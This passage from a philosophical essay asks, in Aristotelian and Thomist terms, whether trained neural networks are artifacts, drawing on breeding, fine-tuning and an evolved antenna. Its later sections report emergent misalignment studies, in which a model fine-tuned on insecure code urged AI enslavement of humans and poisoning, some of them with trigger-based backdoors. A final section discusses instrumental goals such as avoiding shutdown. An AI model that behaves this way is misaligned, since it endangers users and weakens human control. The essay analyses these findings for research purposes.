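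The resemblance fails in the respect that matters for the test. According to Aquinas, reason gains new knowledge by applying its first principles to new cases. An untrained image network can process a million pictures and be no better at recognising cats afterwards, because processing a picture does not change its weights. Its biases are like the grain in a block of wood, which makes some shapes easier to carve than others. The grain belongs to the wood, and a good carver works with it, but it does not shape the wood by itself.

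The modular addition networks give some evidence on this, since without weight decay or a similar constraint they never got past memorizing their examples. Weight decay is a setting in the training program, and it pushed the networks toward the general method in a way the architecture alone did not. A defender may compare the networks trained without it to a seed that fails in a frost, but a frost stops growth that the seed would otherwise carry out, whereas the architecture wasn't already developing toward the general method.

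The optimizer, the program that changes the weights, is a stronger candidate because it does what growth does in a plant. If it belonged to the network, training would look much like growth, with data in place of water and soil. But most of the evidence suggests it belongs to the trainers' apparatus. The same optimizer can train a network for speech, images or chess. Developers can replace it halfway through training, change its settings, or undo a bad day's changes by going back to the previous day's weights. They normally leave it out when they release the network, which works without it. A doctor, by contrast, cannot replace a patient's power of healing, and a patient who lost it would soon die.

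The network helps to determine how it changes, because the gradient depends on its current output and so on its current weights. But the calculation also needs a target, which the trainers supply, and the gradient gives only a direction and a rate. The optimizer still has to use the gradient to change the weights. In Aquinas's terms, the network's present state affects how it receives the change, and the optimizer, as the trainers' tool, brings the change about.

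The defender might then count the optimizer, the loss, the data and the weights as one system, which does contain an inner source strong enough to produce the result. As with the timbers fitted with motors, the defender would have to show that the system is one thing. That is hard because, when a training run ends, the developers usually keep the weights and use the rest of the system to train another network, much as a workshop uses the same tools for its next order.

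### Wheat and horses

Ruby (2026), in *AI is a technology like wheat and horses*, argues that people wrongly group AI with cars and dishwashers, when it belongs with wheat and horses. Ruby defines a technological artifact as anything that people have made or altered to serve their own purposes, so canals and dogs are technology but natural rivers and wolves are not. Wheat and horses also count, although nobody built them the way people build sewing machines. In a built technology such as a car, every part is there for a reason, and the engineer who designed it could explain them all, given enough time.

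The comparison with farming is strongest for breeding. For thousands of years farmers kept seed from the plants that did best, without knowing anything about genes. Training likewise keeps changes that lower the loss, and nobody needs to know what any weight does. In both cases people judge by results and get traits they didn't ask for along with those they did. Breeding can also change a plant greatly. *Marginal Grains* (Kirk, 2026) describes wild emmer and einkorn, two ancestors of wheat, as tall grasses with small seed heads that grew scattered among others and ripened at different times. Wheat now provides a fifth of the world's calories, and although people have reshaped it for their own purposes, it is still a living plant. Someone who holds that networks have natures can therefore argue that shaping a thing thoroughly for human use does not deprive it of one.

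That is correct, and Thomists have reason to agree. McDonald's account explains why it holds for wheat. He says living things generate, feed and mature through active potencies, which the farmer helps and directs. The breeder depends on these potencies too. However many generations he selects, he only chooses which plants will have offspring, while the plants produce the seed and each seed develops into a plant.

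The comparison between farming and training fails here. Wheat keeps growing when a farmer stops hoeing, though perhaps badly among the weeds, whereas a network's weights stop changing when developers stop the optimizer, even if the network keeps processing text. Farmers and developers can both leave the work running overnight, but the process that continues in a data centre is the developers' program. Training, like breeding, selects by results, but nothing in training corresponds to the living plant that produces the variants and grows them.

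McDonald's condition that nature can also bring about the result supports the same conclusion. Wheat had wild ancestors, but there is no wild language model. Many modern crops have no wild form either, such as the seedless bananas in most shops, which growers propagate from offshoots. But an offshoot grows by its own powers once it is in the ground, and the grower helps it do so. The defender may reply that brains are the wild form of neural networks. Brains did inspire them, but a statue also resembles a man without being one, and McDonald remarks that being like nature is not the same as being "of nature".

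He also says that the crop is an effect of art and not of nature, which at first seems to favour the opposite side. Plants grow scattered in nature, while the farmer gathers one kind in one place so that people can harvest it. The two claims are consistent if the crop is the arrangement of plants in a field and the plants themselves are natural, which would make the field of wheat like Tarzan's hammock of living vines.

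Fessl (2026), in *The ultimate horse*, reports that selective breeding has pushed horses to the limits of biology. In 1973 the racehorse Secretariat won the Belmont Stakes by 31 lengths, in a time that no horse has matched since, although people have spent billions of dollars on breeding and training. Having limits does little to distinguish a horse from an artifact, because a bridge has them too. Fessl's question about the harm breeding does is more relevant, since breeders who want more speed can go too far for the horse's own good. If developers make a network faster and less accurate, they may have made a bad trade, but the comparison gives no reason to think that the network is worse off.

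Ruby's point may still hold, since it is mainly about how people should think of AI as a technology. Ruby sorts technologies by how people came to have them and how well they understand the parts, and in those respects a large network is closer to wheat than to a dishwasher. But Ruby's use of "artifact" includes wheat and dogs. A Thomist who calls a network an artifact also claims that it has no nature, and the comparison with wheat is not evidence against that claim unless the network has something that corresponds to the plant's growth.

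### Fine-tuning and teaching

Pre-training, the long first stage of a language model's training, starts from random weights and uses enormous amounts of text. Fine-tuning is later training that starts from the pre-trained weights and adapts the model to a more specific purpose, such as answering questions politely. It usually needs far fewer examples. The abilities the model already has when fine-tuning begins are the last and best of the three candidates for an inner agent.

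Aquinas quotes Aristotle's statement that "All teaching and all learning proceed from previous knowledge", and a model has something like previous knowledge before fine-tuning begins. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on English examples to answer in numbered steps, and it then does the same in French. The examples contained no French, so the model's French comes from pre-training. The method of fine-tuning can also resemble teaching. Aquinas says that a teacher may put examples before the pupil "by way of likeness or of opposition", and developers often do something close to this when they train a model on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected.

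The small number of examples is weaker evidence than it seems. In the one-weight network, training takes three steps to come within 0.01 of the ideal weight of 1.5 if it starts from 0.5, but only one if it starts from 1.46. The second start needs less work because it is closer to the goal, just as a planed board needs less sanding, and nobody would say that the weight of 1.46 had an active power to become 1.5. The French example is better evidence because the earlier ability contributes to the new result, as the pupil's grasp of principles contributes to a proof.

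Some fine-tuning probably only removes an obstruction. The main fault of Fan and colleagues' model was that it often failed to stop writing, and a small change to one setting improved its accuracy. This is much like filing rust from iron, since the model already had the ability and something was blocking it. Not all fine-tuning is like this, because examples can also teach a model facts that appeared nowhere in its pre-training.

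Telling these cases apart is difficult even with people. Quinn (2001), in *Aquinas's Views on Teaching*, wonders how far Aquinas's account really differs from Plato's view that learning is remembering, given that the pupil's first principles already contain the conclusions. Aquinas would say that the principles contain them only potentially. Developers have a partial check that teachers lack, because they can test a copy of the model saved before fine-tuning. If testers find a prompt that makes the old copy do the new task well, the ability was already there. If they find none, the ability may have been missing, or they may have missed the right prompt.

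Aquinas's account fits prompting better than it fits fine-tuning. A language model can often do a new task after reading a few worked examples in its prompt, while its weights remain fixed. The model then has an active potency in Aquinas's sense, or something very like one, because its existing abilities are enough to produce the answer once it has the examples. The person who writes the prompt only supplies signs, which is all that Aquinas thinks a human teacher can do. But the new ability normally lasts only as long as the examples stay in the model's input, while a pupil keeps what they learn after the lesson ends.

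Fine-tuning makes the change last, but by altering the weights directly. In *Question Eleven* an objector argues that one man cannot imprint the likeness of things in another's soul, because that would mean working inside him, which only God can do. Aquinas agrees that the teacher does not do this. The pupil's own intellect forms the concepts, and the teacher causes them only indirectly. Developers who fine-tune a model have the inner access that human teachers lack. Even where the model's earlier abilities shape the result, the optimizer carries out the change. Fine-tuning uses examples as a teacher does, but it changes the model from within, more like surgery.

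How much the examples explain still makes a difference. Aquinas says that a teacher who states things without showing how they follow from what the pupil already knows produces only opinion or belief. In the SEAL experiments, a model learned more from the implications of a passage than from the passage itself. This may resemble Aquinas's point, but a plainer explanation is that the implications give the optimizer the same facts stated in more ways.

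In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that score well. Quinn explains that Aquinas denies anyone can strictly be their own teacher, because a teacher must already have the knowledge completely and a learner must lack it. By that standard, a trainer who can check an answer but could not have found it is not a teacher either. Discovery is a closer comparison, since the model produces the attempts itself. But a person who discovers a proof learns it through the same reasoning that finds it, whereas the model finds an answer and the training program makes the model more likely to find such answers again.

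A defender can therefore claim that a model brings active powers of its own to fine-tuning, and even more clearly to prompting. If Gaine is right, the fact that these powers came from pre-training doesn't by itself count against the claim. But a thing doesn't have to be natural for someone to assist a power it already has. A clockmaker who moves the regulator of a slow clock relies on the mainspring to drive it, and the clock is still an artifact. The doctor and the teacher, moreover, give accidental forms, health and knowledge, to someone who is already a human being. If fine-tuning is a kind of teaching, it likewise adds to something that already exists, and whether that thing has a nature depends on what pre-training produced.

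## The evolved antenna and makers who do not know the form

The Thomist reply that training is an art assumes that people can produce something by art without knowing its form in advance. An antenna that NASA launched in March 2006 on its Space Technology 5 mission is a good test of this assumption. The antenna was a crooked wire whose shape no engineer had drawn. A computer program had found the shape by varying and selecting designs, much as a breeder does.

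### How the program found the shape

The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams, fit inside a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide, and work all the way round the satellite over a broad range of angles. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, describe the search for the first version:

- Each candidate was a set of building instructions. One kind of instruction added a straight piece of wire, and the others turned the direction in which the next piece would go, for example by 30 degrees.
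- Physics software calculated how each candidate would perform, and a formula turned the results into one score. Low scores were good.
- The program made new candidates by randomly altering old ones, and scored those too. One variant of the program kept half of its 50 candidates from each generation to the next.
- The search stopped after 100 generations, or earlier if the scores stopped improving.

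Wires never come out exactly as planned, so the program scored some designs several times, with small random changes to the angles and thickness, and counted only the worst score.

A later paper by Linden, Hornby and colleagues gives the scoring rule for the antenna that flew. Much of it concerned gain, which measures how strongly an antenna sends or receives in one direction, compared with an ideal antenna that treats all directions alike. In most directions the target was 2 decibels. Each decibel short of the target added 1 to the penalty down to zero gain, and each decibel below zero added 3, so a gain of −1 received a penalty of 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. The program weighted the penalties by how much each direction mattered, added them up, and multiplied the total by two other scores, one for even coverage around the satellite and one for how much of the signal bounced back toward the transmitter.

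The first antenna was going through flight tests when a change of launch vehicle put the mission in a much lower orbit. The antenna now also had to cover directions almost straight up. The engineers knew that their first design, with four identical arms, could not do this because of its symmetry. They restricted the search to a single wire without branches, rewrote the scoring, and had a new antenna in less than a month.

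Meanwhile, a contractor had designed an antenna with helical wires by conventional methods. On a mock-up of the satellite, two of the contractor's antennas reached 38% efficiency, one of each kind reached 80%, and two evolved antennas reached 93%. The evolved design took about three person-months of work and the conventional one about five. The comparison is not quite fair, because the contractor had aimed for high gain in a narrower band of directions. Lohn and colleagues thought that expert designers would probably not have come up with a shape like the first one they found.

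### The form in the maker's soul

Aristotle says in the *Metaphysics* that the things that come from art are those whose form is in the soul of the maker. His example is a doctor who reasons backward from health. Health requires a uniform state of the body, that state requires warmth, and the doctor can produce warmth by rubbing. The treatment then goes in the opposite order, from rubbing to health. Aquinas likewise says, in the *Summa Theologiae* article *Whether ideas are many*, that a builder understands the form of the house and makes the house in its likeness. A form that something is made to imitate is its exemplar. The twentieth-century Thomist Jacques Maritain, quoted in an essay from the Theopolis Institute, a Christian study centre, held that before a work passes into matter, its conception "has had to emerge from within the soul".

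Nobody had the antenna's crooked shape in mind when the program started, just as nobody has the weights of a large network in mind before training. If art requires the maker to have the form in mind beforehand, neither the antenna nor the network seems to come from art.

The wire itself is less of a problem than its design, which had no exemplar. Aquinas says in *Question Three* of *De Veritate* that an exemplar can be outside the maker, as long as the maker imitates it on purpose. The engineers had the finished design before anyone bent a wire, so whoever bent it was copying an exemplar, like a mason working from a drawing.

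Training a network does not have these two stages, because the weights come to exist in a computer's memory as the program finds them. But when a company installs a trained model on another machine, it copies the weights on purpose, so the copy has an exemplar even if nobody understands it. It would be odd to call the copies works of art but not the original, so the question is whether the original can count as one.

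### A general idea of the product

Perhaps a maker needs only a general idea of what the product must do. Modern philosophers of artifacts mostly require little more. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Risto Hilpinen says that a maker's intention contains some description of the intended object, and that the object's existence and some of its properties depend on this description. By the standard definition, given in the encyclopedia's current entry on artifacts, artifacts are objects people make intentionally to accomplish some purpose. The antenna easily meets this definition, because the engineers intended to make an unbranched wire of limited size that would cover certain angles, and they made one.

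Amie Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, asks for somewhat more. People can be grossly wrong about a natural kind such as gold, because the nature of gold doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Thomasson argues that makers are partly protected from such errors about the kinds they make, because their own concept helps to settle what belongs to the kind. The engineers could hardly have been wrong about what an antenna is, but they could be completely ignorant of why a particular bend was there. Similarly, the developers of an addition network know that it is supposed to add, but the rotation method was a discovery that Nanda and colleagues could have got wrong, as people can be wrong about gold. So the protection covers what the product is for, but not how it works.

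The antenna's purpose is essential to it, but so are its bends, because most other ways of bending the same wire would ruin it. The makers intended the purpose but not the particular bends, so their intention does not settle everything essential about the antenna.

Aquinas considers makers with general ideas in *Question Three*. Someone who intends only to make a triangle, he says, leaves its size outside his intention, and the size comes about as if by chance. The bends of the antenna were outside the engineers' intention in the same way. But size doesn't affect how good a triangle is, whereas the engineers cared a great deal about the bends and set up the search to tell good arrangements from bad ones and reject almost all the candidates.

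Aquinas is stricter in *Whether ideas are many*, where he says that a builder cannot conceive the idea of a house without having the idea of each of its parts. The engineers did not have an idea of each part of their wire. At most they had the idea of an antenna that performs in a certain way, an idea that fits many possible antennas.

Recent scholars of Aristotle disagree about what a craftsman knows. Some think a craft is mainly knowledge of how to produce something, so that medicine is about healing. Others think it is mainly knowledge of the product, so that medicine is about what health is and what the body must be like to have it, and the steps of the treatment follow from this. On the first view, the engineers had the craft, since they knew how to set up a search that yields a good antenna. On the second, they had only the first part of it, because they could reason from the mission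 to the angles and from the angles to the gain, but not from the gain to the bends. Aristotle's example of the doctor supports the second view, because every step in the doctor's reasoning is about what the patient's body must be like.

The developers of a large network have a vaguer general idea of what they are making than the antenna's engineers had. The antenna's score measured nearly everything the engineers wanted from it. The pre-training loss measures how well a model predicts the next word, while the developers want a model that answers questions or writes programs. Later training on people's preferences narrows this gap, but "a helpful answer" is still much less precise than a gain of 2 decibels.

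### The optimizer as an instrument

The Thomist reply treats gradient descent as the developers' tool, like the axe used to make a couch, and a Thomist can say the same of the evolutionary program. Gloria Frost's chapter on Aquinas, *Efficient Causes Which Act through Another Cause's Power*, explains that a principal cause uses an instrument to reach the principal's end, and that the instrument acts through the principal's power. The evolutionary program served the engineers' end rather than one of its own.

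But Aquinas adds a condition when he discusses instruments in the third part of the *Summa Theologiae*. The principal cause works by its own form, and "the effect is not likened to the instrument but to the principal agent". A couch resembles the couch the carpenter had in mind, not the axe. The antenna's function matches the engineers' idea, but its shape does not resemble anything they had in mind. Calling the program an instrument therefore assumes that the engineers' art already contained a form the program could pass on, and doesn't explain where the shape came from.

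A defender could point out that instruments often settle details. The Jesuit philosopher Francisco Suárez cites Aquinas's principle that an instrument must contribute something of its own to the effect, and a craftsman need not control everything it contributes. Telescope makers, for example, rub two glass discs together with grit between them, in varied strokes, until both surfaces are parts of a sphere. No one guides the grit to each high spot. But the telescope maker already knows that he wants a sphere, and the grinding supplies only the details, whereas the program that searched for the antenna supplied the form as well.

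Papandreou gives a closer case, a flat-pack bookcase from IKEA. Her cousin can assemble one without knowing any carpentry, and it is still a product of art because the instructions contain the designer's knowledge. She compares this to Aristotle's contrast between the master worker, who knows the causes, and the manual worker, who may not. The evolved antenna also came from a set of instructions, but no master worker wrote them. Some were pointless, such as the runs of up to a dozen turns in the first antenna's instructions, where two would have been enough to set the angle.

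The program contained much of the engineers' art. The simulator modeled the physics of antennas, the scoring rule encoded the mission's requirements, and the engineers' experience led them to abandon the four-arm design and forbid branches. Aristotle says in the *Physics* that a helmsman knows what form a rudder should have, while its maker knows which wood to use. The engineers were like a helmsman who can test any rudder and say exactly how a good one behaves, but who has no rudder-maker and tries thousands of pieces of wood instead.

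The instrument answer has the same strength and the same gap for large networks. If a trained network has to resemble what its developers had in mind, their idea of a useful assistant contains little of the detail in its billions of weights. A network trained on text does resemble the text, which is much richer than that idea.

### An exemplar in the training data

The antenna program started from random designs and a score, with no examples of good antennas to imitate, so an exemplar in the data could not explain the antenna. But a language model learns from an enormous amount of writing, all of it by people who had something in mind. Its developers also intend the imitation, since they train it to predict what people wrote. This satisfies Aquinas's condition in *Question Three* that the likeness must be deliberate. He notes that painters often paint someone's likeness by accident, and says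 that such a picture is not made according to that person's form.

However, the developers deliberately imitate the text, while training forms the weights. A violin maker wants an instrument that can play a certain melody well, but the melody is not the exemplar of the violin. Similarly, the addition network was trained on sums and their answers, with no mention of circles or rotations. Its answers match the data, but its method did not come from the data.

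A model that writes good English may contain something like what English speakers have in their minds, such as a grasp of grammar. But the developers did not set out to copy the organisation of a writer's mind, which nobody understands well enough to copy. Any resemblance is closer to the painter's accidental likeness than to a portrait.

Another difficulty is that the data come from many minds. Someone who writes down a recipe has the recipe in mind, but has no idea of the whole collection. In *Whether ideas are many*, Aquinas argues that God must intend the order of the universe, as a general intends the order of an army, and that this order is not the accidental result of a succession of agents who each produce one thing. By the same reasoning, the patterns that run through a billion documents are not an exemplar merely because each document had an author. Developers select and filter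 the documents, somewhat as an editor compiles an anthology, but they have read almost none of them.

Aquinas allows for imperfect copies. A maker may take a model and decide how closely the product will follow it, and his exemplar is then the model together with that degree of likeness. But developers find out where a trained network falls short of human writing by testing it, rather than choosing this themselves.

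The training data therefore help to explain why a language model's answers are so much like what people say. They give the developers an exemplar for the model's behaviour, which the antenna's engineers neither had nor needed, but they give no one an exemplar for the model's inner arrangement.

### Products of trial and error

The remaining possibility is to accept that the antenna's shape and the network's weights are not works of art in Aristotle's strict sense. He has a place for such things, since he says in the *Metaphysics* that makings come from art, from some capacity or from thought, and he distinguishes art from experience. An experienced healer knows that a remedy helped Callias and Socrates when they had a certain illness, while a doctor knows that it helps people of a certain constitution, and why.

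The antenna fits this description of experience rather well. Linden and colleagues say that evolutionary programs automate "cut-and-try engineering". The engineers knew that their antenna worked because they had measured it in a test chamber, but they did not learn from the search why that set of bends was better than others. Aristotle remarks that people with experience can do better than people who have only the theory. The comparison with the contractor's helix is an example, although the contractor had plenty of experience too.

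On Papandreou's account, this has little bearing on the product's status. She says that a house built from experience alone is not strictly a product of art, but it is still a house and an artifact because it has no inner source of its behaviour. Aristotle's idea of art is also narrower than modern definitions of an artifact. For example, someone who deliberately leaves a footprint in the sand makes something on purpose but needs no art to do it.

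A Thomist who defines an artifact as something produced by art should probably say that art produced the antenna in part. The same was true of the domestic olive, but the rest of the olive's production was its own growth, whereas the rest of the antenna's was a search that people set up and ran. The wire did not grow toward its shape, and neither did a network, unless there are other grounds for finding a source of growth in it.

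Papandreou also says that unintended by-products, such as the sawdust from a carpenter's saw, are not artefacts proper. The inner workings of a network are mostly not by-products of this kind. The developers wanted whatever arrangement would lower the loss, as the engineers wanted whatever bends would lower the score, but a carpenter doesn't want sawdust at all. The description better fits the pointless turns in the antenna's instructions and the connections in a network that do nothing useful.

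### Studying a network afterwards

Researchers sometimes learn the form after the thing exists. An engineer could study the evolved antenna and work out why it needs each bend, and Nanda and colleagues worked out how their network adds. This does not make the antenna or the network a work of art. According to *Question Three*, an exemplar belongs to an agent who settles the end beforehand, and knowledge gained later cannot have guided the making. An argument in the same text divides the forms in the mind into those that come from things and those that are directed to things. Interpretability researchers' knowledge of a finished network is of the first kind, like a botanist's knowledge of a plant.

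People who have learned how a trained network works can use that knowledge to make something. If they change a few weights because they understand what those weights do, the change has an exemplar even though the rest of the network had none. They could also build a new network by hand, as anyone can with the one-weight network. Someone who understood the rotation method well enough could in principle calculate all the weights of an addition network and enter them.

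Suppose someone made a network by hand and its weights matched a trained network's exactly. The hand-made network would be a work of art in the strictest sense, because its maker had the whole form in mind, while the trained one would be partly the product of trial and error. Yet both would give the same answers by the same method, and nobody given the two files could tell them apart. It is hard to see how one could have a nature and the other lack it.

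## Emergent misalignment, chance and imposed ends

The evolved antenna did what its engineers wanted, though none of them had drawn its shape. Training can also give a network behaviour that nobody wanted. This matters for the last of the four tests, whether a thing's end is its own. An artifact's end comes from its makers or users, and it is hard to see how they could be the source of something that surprised them.

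### Insecure code and its side effects

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known surprise of this kind. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. No label or comment marked the code as insecure. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It declared that AIs should enslave humans, and it advised a user fed up with their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what people intend or value.

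*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and about 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that the effect did not appear in models fine-tuned on secure code, or in models fine-tuned on insecure code that the request had framed as teaching material. So neither fine-tuning as such nor the flawed code alone seems to be enough to cause it. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes a further experiment in which the researchers trained models to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the request. Those models were misaligned only when the trigger was present.

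### The man in the market

Readers may want to call this result an accident. Aristotle explains accidents in the *Physics* with the example of a man who is collecting money for a feast. The man goes to the market for some other reason, happens to meet someone who owes him money, and gets it. Aristotle says that he got the money by chance because he might have gone there to get it but did not, and because he does not always or usually get money when he goes there.

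Chance in this sense adds no force beyond the reasons the man and his debtor had for going. The man's reason causes the payment only incidentally, as a flute player may be the cause of a house if the builder happens to play the flute. The possible causes are also indefinite, since the man might equally have gone to see a show or avoid somebody. Strictly, only beings that can choose do things by chance. When a tripod falls and lands on its feet, ready for someone to sit on, Aristotle uses the wider word "spontaneity". So a network cannot do anything by chance, but things may happen by chance to the people who train it.

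The discovery of emergent misalignment was a matter of chance in this sense. Betley's team had been studying how well models can describe their own behaviour. Asked to rate itself out of 100, the fine-tuned model gave the security of its code 15 and then its alignment 40, which made the team curious enough to try other questions. Betley told Quanta Magazine that the result was "like a totally accidental finding". The team was glad of the result but had not been looking for it, and such projects do not usually end this way.

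Whether emergent misalignment is itself due to chance is a separate question. If the man in Aristotle's example met a paying debtor every time he went to the market, the payments would not be due to chance, however much they surprised him. A note to Aquinas's *Summa contra Gentiles*, in the English edition *Of God and His Creatures*, defines chance as whatever people do not foresee. By that definition, emergent misalignment was chance for Betley's team and not for anyone who has read their paper. But the same training has the same effect on a model whether or not the trainer has read the paper. Aristotle's test seems better because it depends on how often the result follows.

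### How regular the effect is

Later experiments gave conflicting results on this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. All twelve resulting models became misaligned, giving harmful answers 17% to 35% of the time. After fine-tuning on good advice in the same fields, the rate stayed below 0.5%. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with insecure code and found the effect again in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 models with public weights. Both had more than 200 billion weights.

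*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) makes the widest comparison, combining eight models with thirteen sets of fine-tuning data. Its score measures how far fine-tuning moves a model toward the worst possible behaviour. If the rate of bad answers rises from 20% to 60%, the model has moved 40 of the 80 points available and scores 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for the least susceptible model to 0.565 for the most. They were near zero when the fine-tuning data paired the same prompts with good answers. Size made no clear difference, though the largest model had only 70 billion weights.

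The regular effect of the fine-tuning is a raised rate of harmful answers. Even the worst of Vetter and colleagues' models gave a harmful answer only about a third of the time, so someone could object that harmful answers do not occur "for the most part". That is true of any single answer, but the raised rate appears reliably over many answers, just as a die loaded to show a six a third of the time will show far too many sixes in a thousand rolls.

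The differences between models are a more serious problem. Aristotle allows for exceptions when something impedes a process, so a defender of regularity can say that the effect always follows under the right conditions. But with enough conditions, any coincidence becomes regular. For example, a man who goes to the market whenever his debtor is there with the money will always get paid. The conditions therefore have to be general enough to predict new cases.

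Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, made such predictions. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far a model's internal representation of each of 822 user prompts was from the average of the fine-tuning examples. After fine-tuning, the model gave less harmful answers to prompts that were farther away. Across twelve settings the average correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfect ordering. This pattern was almost absent before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal state before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. These causes are definite enough to measure in advance, unlike the indefinite causes of a chance event.

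The strongest evidence against regularity comes from studies of how fragile the effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a model on risky and then on safe financial advice. The safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment within 40 examples and to keep it from returning when they went back to risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the risky advice made the model misaligned again. Li and colleagues also found that rewriting content in another format, such as code instead of advice, cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average.

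This does show that people can be wrong about which feature of the data matters. In Aristotle's terms, the safety of the advice was at most an incidental cause of the model's protection, as a builder's flute playing is of the house he builds. But an effect can be fragile and still regular. Gunpowder does not explode when damp, yet its explosion when dry is not due to chance.

### The wrong dose

Aristotle also discusses mistakes in *Physics* II.8, such as a grammarian's slip in writing or a doctor's pouring out the wrong dose. He thinks deformed animals are similar failures of nature. A mistake requires an aim that the work missed. Betley and colleagues wanted a model that wrote insecure code and got one, so their fine-tuning did not fail. A company that unknowingly fine-tuned a medical adviser on bad advice would have made a mistake in Aristotle's sense, because it wanted a good adviser.

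The doctor's mistake closely fits the results of Schreiber and Goldstein, whose fine-tuning was like the right drug given in too large a dose. They examined their models every few steps during fine-tuning and found that the models had learned, on average, 93% of the task before any misalignment appeared. In one run with the model DeepSeek-V3.1, the misalignment began after step 8 of about 40. Stopping at that point would have kept nearly all of the skill and avoided the misalignment.

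However, calling something a mistake compares it with an aim but does not explain why it happened. Too much foxglove disturbs the heart because of what foxglove is, whatever the doctor meant to do. The poisoning is both an error of the doctor's art and a regular consequence of the drug. Likewise, emergent misalignment can be a trainer's error and still follow from the training as such.

### Consequences that nobody foresaw

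The maker of Aquinas's triangle does not intend its size, and if he knows no geometry, he does not intend the sum of its angles either. But the angles of every flat triangle add up to two right angles, so the sum, unlike the size, does not come about as if by chance. It belongs to the triangle per se, because of what a triangle is. An effect can therefore be necessary even if its maker did not foresee it.

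Emergent misalignment does not follow as strictly as a result in geometry, but researchers have traced it to causes in the model and the data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. A pattern they called a "toxic persona" was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter and colleagues found similar patterns in their four models. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these patterns, stories about villains and domination came up repeatedly.

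One explanation is that a model trained to predict text has to model the people who write it. Code with hidden flaws suggests an author who does not care whom it harms, and such an author would probably give bad advice on other subjects too. This would explain why framing the code as teaching material made a difference. Nadaf tested a version of this idea on a single model. The model read the same answers twice, once after the speaker was described as reckless and once after the speaker was described as careful. Nadaf compared the model's internal activity in the two cases to find a small set of directions. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning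 the narrow task, and the educational framing did not reduce misalignment in Nadaf's runs.

Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation because, when they simply told models to act evil, the harm did not fall off with distance from the fine-tuning data as it did after fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet tested the rival explanations against one another under the same conditions. The dispute matters little for the question of chance, because both sides explain the effect by what the model had learned earlier and what the new examples contain.

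Surprises can also be welcome, as with GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020. They had trained the model only to predict text, and the loss contained no term for this ability. In hindsight, it is easy to see why the training favoured it. Web pages contain things like lists of English words with their French translations, and a model that picks up the pattern from the first few lines will predict the rest better. Aristotle says that people call fortune good or evil according to the result, so welcome and unwelcome surprises don't need separate classes.

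| Description | What it requires | Emergent misalignment | Learning from examples in a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | A result that nobody aimed at and that seldom follows | No, it recurs under fairly definite conditions | No, it recurs in large language models |
| Error of art | An aim that the work missed | Only if the trainer wanted a well-behaved model | No |
| Per se consequence | A result that follows from what people made and how | Probably | Probably |

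OpenAI had already seen signs in an earlier model of the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, and it built GPT-3 partly to find out how far that ability would grow with size. Researchers now also produce emergent misalignment on purpose to study it. In both cases, people began to aim at something that had first appeared without anyone aiming at it, and the way training brings it about did not change.

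### Fourie on instrumental goals

In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Willem Fourie (2025) uses the same parts of Aristotle to explain another kind of unintended behaviour, the pursuit of instrumental goals. An instrumental goal, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, is useful for reaching many other goals. Researchers have long feared that advanced AI systems will pursue such goals whatever task people give them. Fourie classes these systems as complex artifacts, whose ends people impose through design, training and deployment, and argues that instrumental goals can arise in them in two ways.

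Instrumental goals arise mainly through what Aristotle calls hypothetical necessity. If there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams. If a bed is to be good for sleeping, it must be stable and roughly flat, although wood has no tendency of its own toward sleep. Similarly, to finish a long task, a system must keep running, so avoiding shutdown may become necessary even if no designer wanted it. Other instrumental goals may arise by accident, when a training set, a user's request and the surrounding equipment combine in a way nobody anticipated. Fourie concludes that developers should manage these tendencies, for example by having systems plan over shorter periods, rather than expect to remove them like a bug.

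The account of necessity is convincing, but emergent misalignment does not fit either of Fourie's two classes. A model can write insecure code without recommending antifreeze, since the models trained on "educational" code wrote the same flaws without becoming malicious. The effect also recurs, so it is not an accidental meeting of separate causes. Fourie's account has no place for a regular consequence that serves no end, partly because Fourie reserves per se causation, in the strict sense, for natural things that act by their natures. Aristotle, however, allows per se causes in the making of artifacts. In the *Physics* he says that the art of building is in itself the cause of a house, and that only the builder's being pale or musical is incidental.

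Fourie also largely assumes, rather than argues, that AI systems are artifacts. He says that their ends do not arise from the nature of silicon or algorithms, just as a bed's end does not arise from the nature of wood. But a vine's ends do not arise from the nature of carbon either. The question is whether an AI system's ends arise from the form its material has taken on, which for a network is the form that training gives it.

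### Whose end is a learned goal?

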